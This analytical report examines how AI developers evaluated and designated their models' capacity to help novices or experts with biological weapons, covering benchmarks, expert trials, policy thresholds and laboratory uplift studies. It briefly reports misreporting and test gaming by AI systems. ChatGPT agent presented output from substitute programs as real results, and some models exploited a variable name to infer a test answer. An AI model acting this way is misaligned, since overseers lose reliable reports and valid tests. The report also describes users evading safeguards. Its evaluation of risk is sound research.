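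On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, every model scored above 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of PhD experts, but none reached 80%, the score of the experts' consensus answers. The consensus is the harder comparison but perhaps not the more relevant one, because a chatbot's advice can be useful to a novice without being as good as an expert panel's.

The models did worse than the median scientist on one troubleshooting test and better than about four out of five experts on the other. The format may explain much of the difference, because recognizing a correct answer in a list is easier than producing one. The open-ended test is the better guide to practical help, since a novice with a failed experiment has no list of answers to choose from. But the tacit-knowledge questions were unpublished, so the models could not have found the answers online.

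A third set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio did little to distinguish the models. ChatGPT agent scored no higher than its predecessors, and even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the human average of 40%, so the test could not have justified designating ChatGPT agent but not GPT-4o. The human average was far higher than the 22.1% on VCT, probably because OpenAI used an easier format.

The clearest sign of a new capability came from SecureBio, which tested the agent on tasks that earlier models had done poorly on. On ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, the agent got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison exaggerates the general difference between the models. The sample is also tiny. If o3 had a 15% chance of getting each question right, it would still get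 four or more right in about one of every 20 runs of the test.

SecureBio's other results were mixed. The agent matched o3 on a sample of VCT questions, answering the easy ones and failing the hard ones. It did worse than o3 on two similar tests, but it had apparently changed during testing and begun answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, so those scores are weak evidence of its ability. It got a perfect score in nearly every run of one computer-based design task. On another, it could not install the software it needed, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real results.

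Two SecureBio virologists also questioned the agent for about ten hours. They found it better than earlier models at citing obscure publications accurately and at handling several related requests at once. SecureBio concluded that the agent's ability to find and combine sources gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would help a malicious user. This conclusion is more worrying than most of the scores, and it concerns the feature that set the product apart from o3.

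OpenAI then asked seven outside experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use the agent for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. Its answers approached the level of a specialist, but it was less reliable at using tools. The experts thought it could save days of research, especially for graduate students and for scientists from other fields with laboratory experience.

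The experts were more reserved about novices. They said an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills and the judgment to spot bad advice. The agent gave incorrect details that could set back even "semi-experienced actors" by months and cost them thousands of dollars. But the experts also believed the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice. A setback of months might not stop such a person, though it would stop a casual attacker.

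This evidence fits OpenAI's hedged wording, because the experts saw the largest benefit for people with more training than novices. The tests show a modest improvement over o3, mostly in finding and combining published information. They do not show where the threshold lies, so they cannot confirm OpenAI's view that its earlier models were already close.

### Epoch AI's audit

Ho and Berg published their audit on 13 June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4 and five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. They compared the biological testing that eight AI developers had disclosed. Anthropic had reported ten tests for Opus 4, and OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any.

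Many of the tests were benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions that a computer can grade. They made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had outscored the human experts on most of them within about two years. Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative than the others, which often resembled science quizzes or used artificial mistakes. They questioned what it proves when a model finds an error inserted into a public protocol, since an attacker could look up the correct version.

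For most of the remaining tests, the companies had published so little that Ho and Berg had to take the results on trust. Their main example was the Opus 4 planning trial. Anthropic had disclosed neither the grading rubric nor the range of possible scores, so Ho and Berg could not explain the 125% figure.

They also found that the tests barely addressed the main reasons for doubting that chatbots could enable an attack. Written tests do not measure hand skills, and drafting a plan to get equipment does not show that someone can get it. Virologists have pointed out that laboratories capable of making synthetic viruses are expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention.

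Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests "do not provide strong evidence" that large language models such as Claude "can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons", but also that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible under Anthropic's rule, because tests too weak to establish danger may also be too weak to rule it out.

The audit is less consistent on other points. Its summary describes all of the common public benchmarks as saturated, but the body makes an exception for VCT, the benchmark its authors trusted most. More importantly, their argument applies to more than Opus 4. If a designation is justified when a model passes the public benchmarks and nobody has tested the physical obstacles, one would also be justified for o3, which had the highest VCT score at the time. Ho and Berg described o4-mini as broadly as capable as Opus 4, yet OpenAI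 had designated neither model. Stein-Perlman said that o3's results seemed to suggest dangerous capabilities and that OpenAI had not explained why it thought otherwise.

A case for designating Opus 4 in particular has to rest on what was new about it: the rise in uplift from 1.53 to 2.53 times, the long virology tasks and the specialists' reports. Outsiders could not check most of these results. Ho and Berg's approval of the decision is therefore more convincing as a defense of caution under uncertainty than as confirmation that Anthropic set the threshold in the right place.

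A skeptic could also argue that the physical obstacles, if they are as serious as some experts believe, are a reason to expect little danger even though nobody has tested them, and that high scores on written tests should not change that expectation much. Ho and Berg replied that virologists do not seem to rank hand skills far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They accepted that only physical trials could settle the disagreement, and that even those might mislead if they were too easy or too short. Anthropic's own small laboratory pilot in 2024 had found no uplift.

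### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results because it considered them sensitive, though it gave its full assessment to the outside organizations that tested the model. A detailed rubric for grading weapons plans could help someone improve such a plan. But as Ho and Berg noted, that risk does not explain why a company would leave out a test's maximum score or how it prompted the model.

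OpenAI published more about its human comparisons than Anthropic did about its planning trial, but the ChatGPT agent system card does not state what score on any of the tests would have amounted to High capability. It reports that the agent scored below the median scientist on one test and above most experts on another, without explaining how OpenAI weighed these results against each other.

Readers also cannot easily tell whether a company got the best performance out of its model. Stein-Perlman gives an example from tests of AI research skills. Anthropic reported that one of its models scored 0.21 on a set of tasks where METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. If a company's biology tests understated its models' abilities by a similar amount, a model that seemed well below the threshold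 for dangerous capability could actually be above it.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. They described the Claude 4 planning trial as potentially valuable, but said its value may be limited if outsiders cannot examine the method. They also noted that OpenAI had changed the laboratory-protocol questions from multiple choice to open-ended, which made the test more realistic but harder for others to follow.

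Under their standard, a developer would state which results would rule a capability in or out, describe the human comparison group, and report how uncertain each score was. It would also disclose notable disagreements over what the results meant and how long staff had to interpret them before release. The developer would give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement alongside its own report. Two authors work at SecureBio, which designs tests for both companies, so they are part of the system they criticize.

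The standard would improve the reporting of tests but not the tests themselves. It would have required Anthropic to explain its fivefold limit, and someone might then have noticed before publication that no model could reach that limit.

Complaints about the lack of outside checking have continued. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of a 2026 model, criticizes the company for not asking third parties to verify its claims about chemical and biological risk. It adds that some of the most important judgments may have come from fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing the model's help with chemical weapons.

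## How the companies' wording changed after the first designations

More than a year after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still called its biological designation precautionary. Anthropic's wording had become firmer. By February 2026 it was citing capabilities its models had demonstrated, and by October it was treating even its new small model as over the novice threshold. Both companies had also turned to the harder question of whether their models could help experts create weapons that do not yet exist.

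### OpenAI's continuing precaution

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent, and designated it High on the same precautionary terms. By December the wording had changed slightly. According to Transformer, the company now placed GPT-5.2 "on the cusp" of being able to help a novice do serious harm with biology, which means it had not yet crossed that threshold. OpenAI had used the same words in July for the models that preceded ChatGPT agent. The phrase was probably too loose to show whether five months of new releases had brought the company's models closer to the threshold, though taken literally it would mean they had not.

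The evidence became easier to inspect with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. For ChatGPT agent, the company had not said what score would amount to High capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an "indicative threshold" for each biological test, in most cases the score of an expert who does better than four-fifths of other experts. These are the results on the four tests of practical laboratory knowledge:

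| Test | Indicative threshold for High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Open-ended laboratory-protocol questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. This mattered for only one result, the test of tacit knowledge. Astra's two scores on the test's 60 questions imply that it got 38 right and refused about 16. It therefore got about 86% of the roughly 44 questions it answered right, which is also above the threshold. Unless the refused questions were much harder than the rest, Astra would have passed if it had answered every question.

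Astra's three passes out of four are still weak evidence about Astra in particular. OpenAI thinks the last two tests in the table may be too easy for current models and is considering retiring them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, well above the 31% that OpenAI now uses, yet OpenAI placed o3 below High. Astra failed the open-ended test, which is the better guide to practical help. Its score there is about the same as the 43% that OpenAI first published for o3 and later lowered.

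OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and added that further laboratory studies might change this. But in its summary of findings, the company wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches the High level in biology and chemistry. Someone who read only the summary would think OpenAI had established that Astra reaches this level, when the company had only treated it as High as a precaution.

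In cybersecurity, OpenAI replaced precautionary wording with a finding. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and a month later it stated that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". Testers can resolve this kind of doubt quickly because they can let a model attack real software on an isolated machine and see whether the attack works. In one such test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Testers cannot ethically run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, which helps explain why the precautionary wording has lasted much longer in biology.

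### OpenAI's tests for Critical capability in biology

OpenAI also tested whether Astra had reached Critical in biology, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole engineering process alone. It replaced two of its three older tests with three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data. In one of the retired tests, models had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target without being told how many would. But some interim versions worked out that only one would, because a variable name in the test's software included "single_true".

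In the four current tests, a model predicts experimental results. One test covers how well altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble. The others cover mutations in a human protein, the entry of bat coronaviruses into the cells of other mammals, and the evolution of a virus that infects bacteria. Astra missed the threshold on all four. It came closest on the viral shells, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost exactly the same score on that test. On the coronavirus test, Astra's best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

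OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical". The conclusion is reasonable for the design skills that the tests cover, though OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. The tests provide less evidence about the other way of reaching Critical, since none requires the model to run a project from start to finish. More relevant to that is a SecureBio test in which Astra had to rebuild biological AI models from published papers without help. A version of Astra trained not to refuse reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear gain in independent work, although the task was done on a computer and involved no laboratory work.

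### Anthropic's "demonstrated capabilities"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and kept it under ASL-3. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi called this "a non-trivial decision" and noted that the company was giving priority to preparing ASL-4 protections against CBRN misuse. The doubt was now about whether ASL-3 was enough, whereas earlier it had been about whether a model needed ASL-3.

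In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which it called its strongest biology model to date. According to Transformer, the company applied ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". Anthropic's system card describes the decision as "informed by the testing". This was a change from May 2025, when the company had decided to use the stricter ASL-3 protections on its next model before testing was finished.

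"Demonstrated" is still easy to overread, because Opus 4.6 had demonstrated only performance on tests. Anthropic wrote in the same card that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", and that it had a limited understanding of who might attempt an attack and which abilities they would need. In one test, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly and also get past suppliers' safety checks. Every model could do one or the other, but none could reliably do both. The word means that the protections had a stronger basis, not that the model could take a novice all the way to a weapon.

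### The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Also in February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company now puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall level of risk. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together, and a new model's system card then describes how that model changes the assessment.

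Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. A model meets one of them, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. Most of this wording comes from CBRN-3, but CB-1 leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and applies only to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped a novice with a crude poison that could kill a few people might have met the old definition but would not meet the new one.

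CB-2 concerns novel weapons. The older CBRN-4 threshold applied to models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program. To meet CB-2, a model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to develop such weapons. With the model, a well-resourced team must be able to do everything from designing an agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

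ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's earlier definition of CB-2 concerned assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change a clarification, but replacing a team's most valuable member is a harder standard to meet than helping the team. The new wording could therefore change the outcome for a model that speeds up experts without being able to stand in for them, which is almost how Anthropic described its next major model.

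### Claude Mythos 5 and the higher threshold

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released that model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, was available only to vetted partners.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two treats their underlying model as having CB-1 capabilities, although the company found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes that threshold. It cited the model's ability to provide information specific enough to save even experts substantial time and to combine knowledge from several fields. Given these results and the strength of earlier models, Anthropic would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

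The burden of proof had not changed since 2025, but the company had largely stopped trying to show that its models were below the threshold. It explained that it may analyze a threshold in less detail when the necessary safeguards are already in place, because whether a model crosses it then matters less to the overall risk. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it makes each new CB-1 designation less informative.

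The automated tests for CB-1 had also become much less useful. On one of the two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 77%, down from Mythos Preview's 81%. Opus 4 had scored 83% on its first long virology task a year earlier, though that was the best of five attempts. Anthropic attributed the recent drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded. Because a much stronger model can score lower for giving shorter answers, the test cannot show how much the danger has grown.

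For CB-2, Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion, with less confidence, that Mythos 5 was "near the border" but did not cross the threshold. It considered this judgment much less clear than those for earlier models. Its strongest single piece of evidence that the model did cross the threshold came from an exercise in protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists with PhD-level training, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to design a method of protection.

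Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Outside graders estimated that, without AI, the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days. Anthropic took the ranking as a sign that access to Mythos 5 had canceled out the specialists' advantage.

With only six teams, this is weak evidence, because generalists would take the top two places one time in five if the ranking were random. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The time saved is more impressive, but the graders estimated it rather than measuring it.

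Mythos 5 outperformed every other Claude model at predicting whether altered viral shells would assemble. Several experts who asked it questions said it did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do.

Anthropic argued that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 because it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and had poor strategic judgment, sometimes carrying out plans whose flaws it had itself noticed. These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading scientist, but less convincing reasons to doubt that it could help one. Anthropic did think the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially improve their chances. That might have been enough for a designation under the older CB-2 wording, as ConductAtlas describes it.

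The 2025 policy would also have been stricter about the uncertainty, since a model near the threshold could hardly have counted as "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic instead added safeguards to Fable 5 without making the designation. Classifiers restrict the model's use for advanced biology research and pass such requests to a weaker Claude model, and Anthropic was setting up a program to give vetted biologists fuller access.

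These measures address misuse by customers. Security against theft stayed at ASL-3, although Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state attacker could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's unrestricted biological abilities. Under the old scheme, a designation at the higher level would have called for stronger security.

### How CB-1 became the normal case

Later in June, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 and described its help to people who otherwise could not develop such weapons as "limited", "with uncertainty". In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and again used the broader limits on biology research for that model. Anthropic's summary of its findings (2026) also lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as CB-1.

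Haiku 5.5 is Anthropic's small, fast model for high-volume work such as summarizing. Anthropic gave it only automated tests for chemical and biological risk, without trials or questioning by experts, because it was not among the company's most advanced models. On four tests related to CB-1, it scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5. In May 2025, Anthropic had designated Opus 4 and cleared the smaller Sonnet 4, so the decision at least distinguished one model from another. By October 2026, a CB-1 designation mainly indicated that a model was a recent Claude.

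The companies used cautious verbs throughout. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it would "treat" Sonnet 5.5 as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, but did not say that the model could do so.

Anthropic's decisions on CB-2 now also depend on one another. It cleared Sonnet 5.5 because Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 and Sonnet 5.5 was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. It cleared Haiku 5.5 by comparing it with several stronger models. This is efficient and usually sound, but if Anthropic misjudged the strongest model, its decisions on the smaller ones would rest on the same error.

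### Google DeepMind and developers without designations

Google DeepMind's safety framework distinguishes between nearing a dangerous level of capability and reaching it. Below each level, the framework sets an alert threshold meant to give warning before a model gets there. In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with CBRN weapons, but it did not conclude that the model had reached the level itself. OpenAI's "on the cusp" means much the same thing, but Google's alert is a separate finding with its own name. Readers can tell that Google was worried and that it had not decided the model had reached the level. These two facts are harder to separate when a model is described as "treated as High".

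Google later hired experts to try to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. According to Transformer, such exercises show that models speed up experts' research but tend to confuse novices, because the models flatter users, leave out detail and show poor strategic judgment. If so, the companies' growing attention to expert users reflects their test results as well as their policy changes.

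Other large developers have said much less. At the time of Ho and Berg's audit, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about biological testing. A company that reports no tests never has to admit that it could not rule out a dangerous capability, so its lack of a designation is no evidence that its models are less dangerous than Claude or ChatGPT. A count of designations also partly measures which companies choose to publish.

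### Anthropic's September 2026 threat report

System cards describe what a model can do before release, while Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026 describes what some customers tried to do between December 2025 and August 2026. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) summarizes the threat report's five biological cases. Besides the avian influenza project, they included two grant applications, one for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and one for helping relatives of smallpox evade the immune system. A fourth researcher cataloged toxins from venomous animals, supposedly to find new medicines, and a fifth redesigned lethal toxins.

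*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw the cases as a pattern of state-linked scientists evading its access controls, not as an imminent threat that Claude had made worse. Even this may read too much into the scientists' motives. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the cases whether the work was connected to a weapons program. The scientists may have hidden their locations to keep a program secret, or because they wanted the best available tool and Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries.

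According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the report that its older models Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had been "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic had aimed those models' safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. For its current models, it wrote, "the evidence is no longer certain, and we cannot make that same assurance".

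In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out significant help to novices, and it now used the same language about meaningful help to experts. The newer statement is consistent with the finding that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, because a model can help a skilled scientist without replacing a world-leading one. The judgment about Opus 4 does not settle whether the first designation was a false alarm, because that designation concerned novices.

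The cases provide little evidence about the newest models, since ABC News reports that none of the biological projects used Fable or Mythos. But they do show a limit to what one company's safeguards can achieve. When Claude refused to help with the chikungunya application, the group sent its request to another developer's model with weaker protections. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered.

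### The share-offering filing

Anthropic made its firmest statement in a document written for investors, its 26 October 2026 filing for an initial public offering. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), an article from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, quotes the filing's statement that Anthropic's most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. Anthropic expected the same of future models. It also warned that people had already got around its safeguards in some cases, and that the safeguards could fail or become obsolete.

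Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. One section lists the risks that could make the shares a bad investment. If the statement contains an important falsehood or leaves out an important risk, investors who lose money can sue, and the company is generally liable even if it acted in good faith. Leaving out a risk could therefore cost the company far more than adding a warning, so its lawyers have good reason to include every serious risk and describe it strongly.

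The law also affects the choice of tense. American courts have found that companies can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. "Have demonstrated" was therefore safer wording for Anthropic than saying that its models "may one day" help malicious actors. An investor could have answered the weaker wording by pointing to the Mythos 5 system card, in which the company had already said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

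That earlier statement also limits what the filing adds. "Malicious actors" includes trained scientists and state programs as well as novices, so the sentence could be true even if no Claude model had given a novice significant help. The quoted passage cites no new test. Because Anthropic could face lawsuits over a false statement, the filing is good evidence that the company and its lawyers took the risk seriously, but poor evidence that a model had crossed CB-1, which depends on what people with only basic training can do.

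## Laboratory and computer trials of whether AI helps novices do biology

Few laboratory studies have tested what novices can do with a model's help. The largest so far took place in the summer of 2025, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI made their first designations. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting the main steps of building a virus. Those who could use AI models completed the steps no more often than those who had only the internet.

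### The Active Site trial

Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. One of the study's three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, through which Anthropic co-sponsored it. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The trial's main result gave little support to the warnings of the AI companies that helped pay for it.

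People with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques could not take part. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, where 100 is the norm. The participants fit the companies' definition of a novice much better than they resemble Timothy McVeigh.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using chatbots, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Their only other training was in safety, so they had to find their own methods, work out the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

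The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids, producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The main result depended on the middle three, which the researchers called the core sequence. The researchers supplied the DNA for the virus, so participants could attempt that task without first assembling any.

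The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-3 five weeks before the trial began, and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through. The models' safety classifiers were turned off. The models were still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the cells and viruses were harmless, so refusals probably had little effect.

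The researchers' list of models does not include ChatGPT agent, which came out three weeks into the trial. Claude models accounted for about a quarter of the AI use. Because the trial tested a mixture of mid-2025 models, it cannot show how much Opus 4 alone helped. The results appeared in February 2026, too late to inform either company's decision.

Converted from percentages to people, the results were:

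| Task | Succeeded with AI (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

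### What nine successes can exclude

In the trial's main comparison, four people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and five succeeded in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group would have needed 13 successes for the researchers' test to find a significant benefit, so even a doubling of the success rate, to ten people, would not have been significant. The interval in the last row of the table covers effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

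The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. After the trial, the researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The forecasters expected AI to add 15 percentage points to the success rate, but the trial's 95% interval for the difference only goes up to about 7 points. They also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial cannot rule out. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not let large numbers of novices do this work in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about whether the chatbots doubled a small chance of success.

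Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps. They had not planned this analysis beforehand, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, though several versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

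This figure can't be multiplied across tasks, because the same people tended to succeed at everything. Of the nine people in the internet group who produced the virus, five also assembled the DNA. Fewer than two would have done both if the two skills were unrelated. Three independent gains of 1.42 would nearly triple the chance of completing all three tasks, but the researchers used a model to estimate the gain for the whole core sequence and found it was only 1.32.

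The upper bound of the Active Site result, 2.62, is just under the 2.8 times Anthropic had accepted in its planning trial. With these figures in May 2025, Anthropic could have made only a weak argument for clearing Opus 4, because the Active Site trial left out much of what an attacker must do and the upper bound for virus production alone is 3.3.

### Where the novices got stuck

Of the 76 people with only the internet, 42 succeeded at cell culture. Experts had expected it to be hard because keeping cells sterile and judging their health by eye are standard examples of tacit knowledge. AI also helped most clearly with this task. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without, a statistically significant difference. The AI group as a whole also finished about six days sooner.

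DNA assembly stopped far more people, and many of their difficulties had little to do with manual skill. Participants had to pick the right fragments from 17 candidates and choose suitable reagents. The chatbots often gave wrong sequences and reagents. The AI group requested materials sooner but was no better at requesting the correct ones. In the AI group, 22 people produced at least one nearly correct plasmid and 12 went on to complete the task, compared with 18 and 14 in the internet group.

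The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so an early lead shows up again at later steps.

Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to rate the AI's help lower, while the group without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices learn techniques better from a demonstration than from text, and that they lack the knowledge to spot a chatbot's mistakes or ask the right follow-up question.

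### Two earlier pilots

Anthropic had run a smaller laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people followed basic protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without AI, which left little room for AI to improve the result. The pilot was also tiny. With four people in each group, the benefit would have been significant under Hong and colleagues' test only if everyone with AI had succeeded and everyone without it had failed.

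Anthropic concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had claimed, and Active Site's cell culture results also suggest this. But the pilot's protocols were basic, and novices who can follow a simple procedure may still fail at a long one, as most of Active Site's participants did.

In another pilot, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked employees who had never worked in a wet lab to insert DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, with or without an AI reasoning model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that an untrained person often lacks skill rather than knowledge. Hong and colleagues list such laboratory studies as having ten participants or fewer, too few to measure a moderate effect reliably.

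### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when novices worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between problems with AI and problems without it. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer design and coding tasks, usually one each. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

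Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio, but accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for expert virologists. The largest gain was on a DNA fragment design task, where the average score rose from 17% to 78%.

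By the same measure, the largest effect on any task in the Active Site trial was about 1.8, for cell culture. Both studies used models from the same period, so better AI cannot explain much of the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, infers that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is probably right, but the studies also differ in length, tasks and participants. Several of the ten writers and philosophers may have been unusually good with AI, since some of the study's participants had experience testing language models.

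In one long exercise in designing a virology experiment, novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this erased AI's advantage, although they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If they are right about the paper, much of the chatbots' help was in finding the right source, which a patient attacker might eventually find alone.

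AI models working alone often outscored the novices using them. The novices sometimes ignored good advice or asked poor questions, so a model's test score can overstate what its users will achieve.

About 90% of participants who used AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is limited evidence against ASL-3, because only 11% of participants used Opus 4. The measure also relied on what participants happened to mention, and they were answering exam questions, whereas Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block long chains of weapons assistance.

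### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run similar studies. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used AI rather than the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). It also found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people fix failed experiments.

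Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported the first figure as "almost five times more likely". This overstates the effect, because the figure is also an odds ratio. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

AISI had some of its AI-written protocols tried in a laboratory to check its scoring. This showed that the instructions could work, but not that a novice could carry them out. Transformer quotes the institute's finding from internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have AI. This does not necessarily conflict with the Active Site result, because success with AI shows uplift only if people without it do worse. In Active Site's trial, 53 people in the AI group succeeded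 at cell culture, but so did 42 people who had no AI. AISI said it hoped to publish more of this work, which would make it possible to compare its novices with people who had no AI.

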